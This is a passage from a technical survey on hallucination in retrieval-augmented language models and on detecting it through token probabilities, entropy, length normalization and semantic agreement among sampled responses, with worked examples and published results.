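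*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern for wrong citations. Two Llama models wrote reports from up to 15 documents and cited a document by number for each statement. The FFNs changed the token's vector more when the citation was correct. Dassen and colleagues suggest that recall can help a model confirm what it has read. The two findings may both be right, because *FACTUM* measured the size of the FFN's contribution rather than its effect on token probabilities, and citing the wrong document is a different error from adding an unsupported fact. But greater recall cannot by itself be a sign of hallucination.

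The conflict is also hard to locate in particular heads. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes experiments in which heads that favored the source and heads that favored memory switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly.

Models may rarely contradict a clear passage outright. In tests reported in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single conflicting passage at least 94% of the time, even when they were highly certain of their own answer. However, *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) cites studies in which large models sometimes rejected contradictory evidence. Neither result covers true additions such as Presley's birth year, which a model can make without contradicting the passage.

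Certainty may not help detect such additions. Sun and colleagues tested perplexity, a standard measure. It falls as the mean log-probability of the tokens rises, so low perplexity means high probabilistic certainty. Its AUROC on *RAGTruth* was 0.51 for Llama 2 7B and 0.62 for Llama 3 8B. These figures pool the three tasks, so perplexity could perform better within a single task.

Copying from the source might still make a model more certain of its predictions. *INTRYGUE* (2026) examines induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. Disabling five of these heads reduced the model's certainty more than disabling five random heads did. The induction heads were also less active in hallucinated RAG answers, and their activity separated these answers from the others with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.73. A response that doesn't copy from the source lacks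 this boost, although strong recall from training could make up for it.

### A source without the answer

Search systems often return passages that are on the right topic but don't answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a source sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a rater can apply the definition without knowing the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the rating, and its ratings matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately hard examples. It rated the source insufficient for 55% of the questions in Musique, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several passages.

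Models often answer questions even when the source does not contain enough information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. With passages, Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusal rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of this fall is desirable, since the passages often contain the answer. But when the passages were insufficient, the models still gave many wrong answers instead of declining, and they answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases.

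Joren and colleagues use "hallucinate" only for wrong answers. Under the definition used here, most of the correct answers are also hallucinations, because the source doesn't support them. For example, one question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The passages list the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, so a model that names the role must draw on parametric knowledge. Other correct answers were lucky guesses on yes/no questions, and a few were rating errors. The tested models date from 2024, and newer ones may decline to answer more often.

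If neither the source nor training supplies the answer, the model's certainty should fall. Suppose a user asks for the name of Presley's first school and the passage mentions only the move to Memphis. A model that never learned the name should spread its probability over many schools, and several sampled responses should give different names. But a model that did learn the name can answer with high certainty, as with the birth year. A model might also give a wrong school with high certainty if the passage mentions one.

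Irrelevant passages may also distort certainty. Joren and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that any context makes models more confident. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a different effect, in which adding a passage made six models disregard answers they had given correctly without one in over 60% of cases, even if the passage was irrelevant. Certainty could therefore plausibly drop when the source lacks the answer, but a topical passage could hide the drop.

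### Random sampling of tokens

Sampling can select a word to which the model assigns a low probability. In the earlier example, top-k sampling produced Nashville instead of Memphis one time in nine. One wrong word can lead to more errors because later tokens depend on it. After "moved to Nashville", a clause about the city's recording studios becomes more probable.

There is little direct evidence of how many hallucinations sampling causes. In their audit of dialogue models, Dziri and colleagues conjectured that models often give the correct response the highest probability, but that top-k or nucleus sampling then selects a different one. They used nucleus sampling with p = 0.6 for every model, so their results don't test the conjecture. Greedy decoding would remove this cause but not the others. For example, a model trained to produce claims about having hobbies would still produce them,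 and a model that lacks the answer would still output its most probable guess.

This cause should leave the clearest trace of all, because an unlikely token lowers the probability of the response by definition, and other samples will probably say Memphis. But the trace may be small. In a reply of 20 tokens, replacing a token of probability 0.6 with one of 0.1 lowers the mean log-probability by only 0.09, using natural logarithms. Choosing "Tennessee", which has a probability of 0.2 and which the source supports, lowers it by 0.05, so a harmless choice of words can look much like an error.

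### Rewards for guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why models guess when they lack the answer. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. They attribute the guessing partly to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, and partly to the later training and grading that turn it into an assistant.

Their argument about pretraining compares generating statements with judging them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, with |V| and |E| their sizes. Now use the model as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, which the argument assumes to be free of errors, and half are false statements chosen uniformly at random. If the classifier is wrong at rate c,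 the model generates false statements at a rate

err ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often a statement exceeds the threshold in the model's output and in the training distribution. The factor of 2 is easiest to see for false statements that the classifier accepts. Each has a probability above 1/|E| in the model but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates these statements more than twice as often as they appear in the test. The two subtracted terms come from the valid statements that the classifier rejects.

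Birthdays are a case where c is large, because no pattern connects a person with a date and a model cannot judge a birthday it has not seen. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small. The usual pretraining objective also pushes δ toward zero. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. They don't consider hallucination inevitable, because a system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors, though it is not calibrated in this sense.

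Grading then discourages models from saying "I don't know". Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use such binary grading. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. With t = 0.9, an error loses nine points, so an answer has a positive expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds 90%.

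Later papers accept much of this argument but question its scope. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that language models used as graders may accept fluent errors, which would reward bluffing even more. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues say both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess contribute to hallucination, but don't separate the two empirically. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real facts with unanswerable questions. The model can't retrieve an answer to either kind, so missing knowledge alone would not easily explain a difference in its behavior.

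*Innovation* (2026) describes a limitation of the 2024 framework by Kalai and Vempala on which the pretraining argument builds. That framework has no prompts and counts a statement as a fact only if it belongs to the document distribution. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore be hallucinating whenever it made a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version adds prompts and treats errors more generally. Its survey of benchmarks shows that models have an incentive to guess, but not how much of their behavior this incentive explains.

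The pretraining argument is less relevant when the user supplies a source. If the passage gives Presley's birthplace, the model doesn't have to recall it, so how often the fact appeared in training no longer matters. The argument could still explain false additions from memory, but it doesn't address true additions, which also count as hallucinations here.

Kalai and colleagues note that binary grading rewards guessing in RAG too, whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. This could help explain why models in Joren and colleagues' tests answered when their sources were insufficient. Benchmarks that check whether the source supports an answer change this incentive only partly. On FACTS Grounding, an evasive answer earns no credit, so a model scores no worse by attempting a full one. On Vectara's leaderboard, a model can lower its hallucination rate by declining to summarize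 difficult articles.

A model that guesses because it lacks knowledge should show low certainty, at least before any training that follows pretraining. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Comparing those answers would have revealed the uncertainty. Later training can weaken this signal. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained GPT-4's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. A model rewarded for decisive answers might give one guess a high probability. Calibration also compares a model's probabilities with whether its answers are correct, not with whether the source supports them.

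## Certainty from token and sequence probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every token it generates, so a certainty score based on these probabilities requires almost no extra computation. Combining the probabilities into one score is difficult because each depends on the model's tendency toward certain phrasings as well as on what it has learned about the facts, and a response may contain hundreds of tokens.

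### Entropy at a single token

Early work looked at tokens one at a time. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, argued that the various explanations of hallucination in captioning, translation and table-to-text generation share a theme, which is the model's uncertainty about the next token. They measured it with entropy. If c is everything the model has so far, meaning the source and the tokens already written, the entropy of the next token is

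H = −Σ p(v | c) × log p(v | c)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. With natural logarithms, an even split between "Tupelo" and "Memphis" has an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 0.9 to 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33. The value belongs to the position in the text, so it stays at 0.33 even if sampling happens to pick the token with probability 0.1.

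The source would support some of the tokens in that sum and not others. A model with almost no chance of hallucinating must give the unsupported tokens almost no probability, so they add almost nothing to the entropy. But entropy can also be high because the model is choosing between "Memphis" and "Tennessee", both of which the source supports. And entropy is very low when a model gives an unsupported token a probability of 0.99. Xiao and Wang accept that a very confident model can still hallucinate, so they tested whether entropy and hallucination are linked.

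Xiao and Wang also split the entropy into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's limited learning, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data, which may allow several good continuations. To estimate the two parts, they trained five versions of each model. The aleatoric part is the average of the five versions' entropies. The epistemic part is the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the aleatoric part, so it is large when the versions disagree.

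If three versions of a model each give three possible tokens a probability of one third, each version's prediction has an entropy of 1.10, and so does the averaged prediction. The epistemic part, which is the difference between the two, is zero. If each version instead gives 0.98 to a different token, each prediction has an entropy of only 0.11, but the averaged prediction still gives each token one third, so the epistemic part is 0.99.

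In image captioning, where the image is the source, hallucination rose with entropy in all four models that Xiao and Wang tested. Among the verbs they labeled by hand, 0% to 3% were hallucinated when entropy was at most 0.8, compared with 22% to 44% when it exceeded 4.0. Epistemic uncertainty correlated with hallucination more strongly (0.27 to 0.36) than aleatoric uncertainty (0.13 to 0.30) in every model, though both correlations were weak.

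For table-to-text generation, they used ToTTo, a collection of Wikipedia tables with one-sentence descriptions. They averaged the entropy over each sentence the model wrote and compared the lowest, middle and highest 5% of sentences. People rated faithfulness and fluency, and BLEU measured the overlap with a human-written description.

| Average uncertainty | Faithful (%) | Fluent (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
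| Low (0.04–0.27) | 99.0 | 100.0 | 72.8 |
| Medium (0.83–0.89) | 78.9 | 87.3 | 31.5 |
| High (1.83–3.74) | 41.3 | 46.0 | 10.2 |

The fall from 99.0% to 41.3% is the paper's most striking result, but fluency falls almost as far. More than half of the high-uncertainty sentences were not fluent, so high entropy partly reflected tables on which this small, older network failed altogether. Current models rarely write broken sentences. The result is therefore weak evidence that entropy can be used to detect unsupported claims in fluent text.

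### Penalizing uncertainty while writing

If uncertain tokens are more often hallucinated, a program could avoid them as it writes. Xiao and Wang changed beam search so that it ranks each partial response y by

log p(y | x) − λ × u(y | x)

Here u is the uncertainty accumulated over the response, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0 this is ordinary beam search. They tried the aleatoric part, the epistemic part and the total as u. The table gives results for one captioning model. Its λ values for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are not comparable, because epistemic uncertainty is much smaller.

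| Penalty | Hallucinated objects (%) | Objects mentioned | Generic captions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 7,328 | 0 |
| Epistemic, λ = 20 | 4.9 | 7,078 | 0.2 |
| Epistemic, λ = 80 | 3.6 | 6,493 | 4.6 |
| Aleatoric, λ = 1 | 4.7 | 6,800 | 1.0 |
| Aleatoric, λ = 4 | 4.1 | 4,349 | 28.4 |

The percentages imply about 400 hallucinated objects without a penalty and about 230 with the strongest epistemic penalty. That penalty removed about 170 hallucinated objects and about 670 correct ones, roughly four correct objects for each hallucinated one. Losing some of the correct objects may be harmless, since the human-written captions mentioned only 6,114 objects. The strong aleatoric penalty did much more damage. Over a quarter of the captions produced with it were generic, such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for".

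The benefit was smaller on tables. People judged 79 of 100 sentences faithful without a penalty, 84 with λ = 10 and 80 with λ = 20, differences that chance could explain. The number of fluent sentences fell from 92 to 83 and then to 73. The penalized sentences also contained less information. For example, a description of an athlete's 164 points at the 2008 Olympics was reduced to a statement that he had scored 164.

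Wan and colleagues later tried the method on dialogue with GPT2-small. FaithCritic labeled 65.0% of replies faithful with the penalty and 66.0% without it on FaithDial, 43.7% and 43.2% on CMU-DoG, and 13.2% and 12.1% on TopicalChat. They concluded that controlling uncertainty token by token does not effectively reduce hallucination in this task and turned to scores for whole responses. Results from one small model are limited evidence for that conclusion, but the captioning results also suggest that avoiding uncertain tokens removes a lot of supported content.

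### Sum, mean and perplexity

The simplest score for a whole response is its log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Each term is zero or negative, so every added token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged. Dividing by the number of tokens n gives the mean log-probability, which Wan and colleagues use as probabilistic certainty. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative mean. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens. The sum can rank responses differently from the other two scores:

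| Response | Sum | Mean | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens, each with probability 0.5 | −2.77 | −0.69 | 2.00 |
| 10 tokens, each with probability 0.7 | −3.57 | −0.36 | 1.43 |

The four-token response scores higher on certainty by the sum, but the ten-token response scores higher by the mean. A system that picks the candidate with the highest sum will therefore tend to pick short replies, including "I don't know", regardless of what the source contains.

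Dividing by length has a weaker theoretical basis. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes it as an ad hoc solution, and Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024) point out in *MARS* that the resulting scores are not a probability distribution. Suppose a model can give only two responses, each two tokens long, with probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64. Length normalization takes the square root of each, giving 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4 instead of 1.

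There is evidence both for using the sum of token log-probabilities and for normalizing it by length. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) recommends the unnormalized log-probability of the model's most likely response, which greedy decoding approximates in one pass. In its tests, this beat methods that require many samples, and dividing by length could make the estimate worse. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) reports that normalizing the probabilities inside its score made little difference on short answers about images, but the normalized version was the best method tested on long-form answers. The sum is reasonable for answers of a few words, but it mostly measures length when responses vary from one sentence to several paragraphs.

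### Length bias after normalization

Dividing by length doesn't completely remove the effect of length. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) fitted straight lines relating uncertainty scores to response length, using 2,000 examples from each of several datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B translating German into English, uncertainty based on the summed score rose with length, with a slope of 0.45 on normalized scales. The length-normalized scores had a much smaller bias in the opposite direction, with slopes of −0.08 for perplexity and −0.11 for mean token entropy.

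A likely reason for the reversal is that long responses contain more tokens that are easy to predict. After "Tupelo", the word "Mississippi" is nearly certain, so it raises the mean without adding evidence that Tupelo is right.

Vashurin and colleagues correct a score u by subtracting the value that the fitted line predicts for a response of that length. What remains is how uncertain the response is for its length. This would be a mistake where length really does affect quality. In their data, longer solutions to math problems were less often correct, while longer summaries had slightly better support from the article. For such tasks they fit a second line that predicts quality from length, and they use it to put the real trend back:

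corrected u = u − (uncertainty predicted from length) − (quality predicted from length)

The second line requires some responses with known quality. Vashurin and colleagues measured the benefit with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 if a score is no better than chance at picking out the worst responses to reject and 1 if it ranks the responses perfectly. Correcting perplexity raised the ratio by 0.09 on math problems but by only 0.01 on news summaries, where correcting the sum raised it by 0.03. Gains were often larger in translation. Length was evidently not the main problem for summaries, the task closest to the ones considered here.

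### Weighting tokens by their importance

The mean log-probability counts every token equally, so predictable words can raise it even when the model is unsure of the one word that matters. Suppose a user asks where Presley was born, and the model gives "Memphis" a probability of 0.5 whether it answers "Memphis" or "He was born in Memphis". If each of the other four words in the sentence has a probability of 0.95, the mean is −0.69 for the single word and −0.18 for the sentence, although the model is equally unsure of the city in both.

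Several methods therefore give each token its own weight w and add up w × log p. Setting every weight to 1 gives the sum, and setting every weight to 1/n gives the mean.

*Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) presents TokenSAR, which sets the weights by deleting tokens. A separate model measures how similar in meaning the response is with and without a given token, and the token's relevance is 1 minus that similarity. Each token's weight is its relevance divided by the total, so the weights add up to 1. In one example, a model asked for the ratio of mass to volume responds "density of an object". "Density" gives the answer, but the model is extremely uncertain about "of". In answers from OPT-13b, an older open model, to questions about short passages, Duan and colleagues found that most tokens had low relevance and that together these tokens accounted for most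 of the uncertainty.

MARS, the method of Bakman and colleagues, sets the weight of each token to

w = 1/(2n) + u/2

where u is the token's share of the importance, and the shares add up to 1. Half of the weight is thus spread evenly, as in the mean. To find u, they remove one phrase at a time and have a small model judge whether the shortened answer still matches the full one, given the question. Working with phrases keeps "William" and "Shakespeare" together. They then trained a network of 110 million parameters to find the phrases and their importance in one pass, which makes the method cheap.

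If all the importance falls on "Memphis", the scores for the two replies are as follows:

| Score | "Memphis" | "He was born in Memphis" |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | −0.69 | −0.90 |
| Mean | −0.69 | −0.18 |
| MARS | −0.69 | −0.44 |
| TokenSAR | −0.69 | −0.69 |

TokenSAR gives the two replies the same score in this idealized case, and MARS removes about half the difference between their scores. In practice the gain is modest. Across four chat models and two sets of trivia and science questions, Duan and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.678 for TokenSAR, 0.644 for the length-normalized score and 0.675 for the plain sum. The weighting mostly recovered the AUROC lost through length normalization.

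Both teams tested whether answers were correct, and their weights may not work well for finding unsupported content. If the user asks where Presley was born and the model replies "He was born in Tupelo in 1935", deleting the year hardly changes the answer. The year would therefore get a low weight, even though it is the only part the source doesn't support.

### What the score mixes together

A token can have a low probability for several reasons, and only some of them relate to error. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish uncertainty about what to mention next, how to word it, and the content of the claim. After "He moved to Memphis", a model might continue with Presley's family or with his age. The source supports both, but they share the probability, so each gets less.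 Probability can also be split between "moved" and "relocated", but only a split between "Memphis" and "Nashville" suggests that the claim could be wrong.

Xiao and Wang's results for tables show how this can penalize good content. Sentences with medium uncertainty were the most likely to include more facts from the table than the human-written description did. They suggest that facts people mention only sometimes are harder to predict, even when the table contains them.

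Claim-conditioned probability, the method proposed by Fadeeva and colleagues, tries to isolate doubt about content. It takes the ten most probable alternatives to a word, substitutes each one, and uses an entailment model to compare the new text with the original. An alternative that entails the original counts as the same claim, and one that contradicts it counts as a rival claim. The method ignores neutral alternatives because they would have said something else. The score for a word is

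(probability of the same claim) / (probability of the same claim + probability of rival claims)

In the earlier example, the probabilities after "moved to" were 0.60 for Memphis, 0.20 for Tennessee and 0.10 for Nashville. If the model writes "Memphis", then "Nashville" is a contradiction, while "Tennessee" is neutral, because moving to Tennessee doesn't imply moving to Memphis. The score leaves out neutral words, so using only these three words it is 0.60 / 0.70, or about 0.86. If sampling had picked "Nashville", the score would be 0.10 / 0.70, or about 0.14. Function words such as "the" always score 1, and a claim's score is the product of its words' scores.

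Fadeeva and colleagues asked models to write biographies and checked each claim against Wikipedia. With labels from an automatic fact-checker, their method had an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral 7B, compared with 0.59 for the product of the token probabilities and 0.58 for perplexity. On 100 claims by Vicuna 13B that people had labeled, the three figures were 0.78, 0.67 and 0.65. The extra computation lengthened generation by 3% to 8%. The models wrote without a source, so the test concerns factuality. The improvement still shows that choices of wording and topic account for much of the noise in ordinary probability scores.

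The same problem affects whole responses. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Each wording gets only part of the answer's probability. Suppose a model gives Tupelo a total probability of 0.6, divided equally among three wordings, and gives Memphis 0.4 in a single wording. The most probable response is then "Memphis" at 0.4, against 0.2 for each wording of Tupelo, the better answer.

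Token probabilities also reflect how ordinary a text is. A stock phrase is easy to predict whether or not it is true, while an unusual name may have a low probability even when it is copied correctly from the source. The generic captions that a strong aleatoric penalty produced are an extreme case of ordinary text.

Finally, the score reflects both the source and what the model learned in training. Agnimo and colleagues describe methods based on pointwise mutual information, which compare a token's probability with and without the input. A method that removed only the source passage would give 1935, Presley's birth year, a score near zero if its probability stayed about the same. "Tupelo" would score log(0.9/0.3), or 1.10, if the passage raised its probability from 0.3 to 0.9. But if its probability was already close to 0.9 without the passage, "Tupelo" would also score near zero even though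 the passage supports it, so a low score doesn't show that a claim lacks support.

### Which models reveal their token probabilities

Anyone who runs a model with open weights can read all of its token probabilities, including those for existing text. *RAGTruth* contains annotated responses but not their probabilities, so Agnimo and colleagues computed them by teacher forcing. They fed each input and its original response back into the model that had generated the response, and recorded the probability of each token given the ones before it. If the original model is closed, one could use a different open model. Fadeeva and colleagues warn that this measures how unlikely the text is under the substitute model, which might have generated something quite different.

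Commercial interfaces return token probabilities for fewer models than they once did. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 models provide them, and a developer in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* shows a working request to GPT-4.1 nano for the top 20 alternatives at each position. For the GPT-5 series, another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". OpenAI does provide them for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 when the developer turns reasoning off. In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, however, a developer reports that GPT-5.1 without reasoning returned them for ordinary text but gave an empty list when the output had to follow a fixed data format.

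Within about a year, Google made token probabilities available for Gemini models and then stopped offering them for some newer ones. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced the feature on Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform, in July 2025, and Google listed the evaluation of RAG systems among its uses. In 2026, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned token probabilities but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash did not. According to the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro supported them for a time, then began to reject requests for them.

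These are mostly reports by individual developers, and none covers the newest models of late 2026. But they show that a company can withdraw access to these scores for a model already in use, which is a risk for any product that depends on them. Partial access also limits some methods. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Fadeeva and colleagues could get only five alternatives per position instead of ten. In a separate test, using five lowered the AUROC of their method by 0.02.

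### Preference training and hidden reasoning

Even with full access to a modern assistant's probabilities, they don't mean quite what they did before the model's later training. Nakkiran and colleagues studied this by estimating the total probability of each answer across all its wordings. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those that gave the same answer, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if, among questions where its confidence is 70%, its most common answer is right 70% of the time. They ran more than 650 such tests on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and math questions.

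Nearly all base models, which have only been pretrained, were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones did about as well as large ones. The proposed explanation is that the pretraining objective favors calibration. If a base model were right only 60% of the time when its confidence was 70%, lowering the probability of those answers would improve its predictions. Pretraining should lead to such a simple improvement, as long as the model can predict which answers it is likely to give before it writes the first token.

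Training on human preferences rewards responses that people like, so it doesn't correct an answer whose probability is too high. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and one trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than one that was then trained with direct preference optimization, a common method that uses preferred and rejected responses. Many other assistant models were also miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident.

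AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so overconfidence alone doesn't lower it. It falls when training pushes the probabilities of right and wrong answers alike so close to 1 that little difference is left to rank them by. These tests also gave the models no source, so they compared confidence with whether an answer was true rather than whether a source supported it.

A separate problem is that base models became underconfident in the math tests when they wrote out their steps before answering. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many samples gave a different one. Such a model cannot predict its answer at the start because it has not worked it out yet.

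When the reasoning is hidden, the probabilities of the visible answer leave out most of the doubt. Let r be one possible course of reasoning. The probability of an answer y is then

p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(y | x, r)

with the sum taken over all possible courses of reasoning. Suppose the reasoning settles on Tupelo in 60% of runs and on Memphis in 40%, and the model then states its conclusion with a probability of 0.99. An interface that returned token probabilities for the final answer would show 0.99 in either case, although the true probabilities of the two answers are about 0.6 and 0.4. The visible tokens contain only the last factor, p(y | x, r), for the one course of reasoning that the model happened to follow. Running the model several times and comparing its answers would reveal the split, and that requires no token probabilities at all.

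## Certainty from agreement among sampled responses

Comparing several responses to the same input can reveal uncertainty that the probability of a single response does not show. It also helps when an answer's probability is split among several wordings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that, asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. If these count as three different answers, their entropy is 0.94, the same as if the second answer were "Rome". Combining the two wordings of "Paris" gives that answer a probability of 0.9 and lowers the entropy to 0.33.

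A longer reply can be worded in many more ways. If a reply contains five places where two synonyms are equally likely, there are 32 versions of it. Each has a probability of at most about 3%, even if every reply the model is likely to generate means the same thing.

No program can list every wording of a meaning, so agreement-based methods sample several responses to the same input, compare them in pairs and turn the comparisons into a score. The source affects this score only through the responses.

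This method works only if the samples can differ. How much they differ depends on the temperature, a setting that concentrates the token probabilities when low and evens them out when high. At temperature 0, decoding is greedy and every sample is the same, so the scores are useless. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results on trivia questions at 0.5, because higher temperatures gave more varied but less accurate answers.

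### The Agreement Score

Suppose a user asks where Presley was born, and the model has the sentence about Tupelo and Memphis as its source. The program samples five replies:

- Tupelo 1: "He was born in Tupelo, Mississippi."
- Tupelo 2: "Presley's birthplace was Tupelo, Mississippi."
- Tupelo 3: "Tupelo, Mississippi, is where he was born."
- Mississippi: "He was born in Mississippi."
- Memphis: "He was born in Memphis."

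The source supports the first four and contradicts the last. Suppose an entailment model gives these probabilities that the reply in each row entails the reply in each column:

| Premise | Tupelo 1 | Tupelo 2 | Tupelo 3 | Mississippi | Memphis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tupelo 1 | – | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Tupelo 2 | 0.9 | – | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Tupelo 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | – | 0.9 | 0 |
| Mississippi | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | 0 |
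| Memphis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Wan and colleagues measure semantic certainty, meaning how strongly the model favors the meaning of a response, with the Agreement Score. It adds up the entailment between one response and the other samples:

AS(sᵢ) = Σⱼ Entailment(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Their sum also includes the response itself, which adds about 1 to every score and doesn't change the ranking. They describe Entailment as the probability that two responses entail each other. An entailment classifier, however, judges one ordered pair at a time, and the scores depend heavily on which order the program uses:

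| Reply | Others entail it | It entails the others | Weaker direction of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each Tupelo reply | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Mississippi | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Memphis | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the score measures how strongly the other samples entail a reply, "He was born in Mississippi" ranks highest. The source supports this reply, but the Tupelo replies are more informative. A vague reply follows from many specific ones, so this version of the score favors vague replies. Requiring entailment in both directions, as in the last column, removes that advantage and ranks the Tupelo replies first.

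Measuring how strongly a reply entails the others also puts Tupelo first, but this measure favors replies that add details. Suppose Tupelo 1 also gave the year 1935, which the source doesn't contain. It would still entail the other Tupelo replies and the Mississippi reply, so its score would stay at 2.7. The other two Tupelo replies would no longer entail it. If the probability that each entails it fell to 0.1, their scores would drop to 1.9, and the reply with the unsupported year would rank first. Under mutual entailment, that reply would score 0.3 and the other two 1.1 each.

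In tests on four dialogue models, Wan and colleagues found that faithful responses had higher Agreement Scores than hallucinated ones. The relationship was weak. Agreement Scores correlated with hallucination at −0.07 to −0.17, compared with −0.17 to −0.27 for probabilistic certainty. FaithCritic, which supplied the hallucination labels, and the entailment model are both built on the language model RoBERTa-large, so they may share some mistakes.

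### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings. Kuhn and colleagues put two responses in the same cluster if each entails the other. They attach the question to both, because the single word "Tupelo" states nothing by itself but is a full answer to "Where was Presley born?" The program compares each new response with one member of each existing cluster and starts a new cluster if none matches. If p(c | x) is the total probability of the responses in cluster c, the semantic entropy of input x is

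SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) × log p(c | x)

where the sum runs over the clusters. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also define a discrete version that needs no token probabilities. It sets p(c | x) to the share of samples in each cluster. The Presley replies form clusters of three, one and one, with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so

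SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95 nats

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is in nats. Five replies with the same meaning would have an entropy of 0, and five with different meanings would have 1.61 nats, the maximum for five samples.

The main version in Farquhar and colleagues' paper uses length-normalized token probabilities. It adds up the probabilities of the replies in each cluster and divides each total by the sum over all clusters, so the shares add up to 1. If each Tupelo reply had a normalized probability of 0.7, the Mississippi reply 0.5 and the Memphis reply 0.4, the shares would be 0.70, 0.17 and 0.13, and the entropy would be 0.82. In their tests, the discrete version performed about as well.

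The result also depends on the rule for merging responses. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) describes a looser rule, which merges two responses if entailment is more probable than contradiction in both directions. Suppose the classifier takes the Mississippi reply as premise and a Tupelo reply as hypothesis, and gives probabilities of 0.1 for entailment, 0.05 for contradiction and 0.85 for neutral. The looser rule merges these replies, which leaves clusters of four and one, and the entropy falls from 0.95 to 0.50.

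The stricter rule can raise false alarms. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The program put them in separate clusters, so the score wrongly indicated that the model was unsure.

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, an older open model with 30 billion parameters, sampling ten answers per question. The questions came from CoQA, which supplies a passage with each question, and TriviaQA, which requires the model to recall facts from memory.

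| | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of meanings, correctly answered questions | 1.27 | 1.89 |
| Average number of meanings, wrongly answered questions | 1.77 | 3.89 |
| AUROC, number of meanings | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| AUROC, semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.83 |

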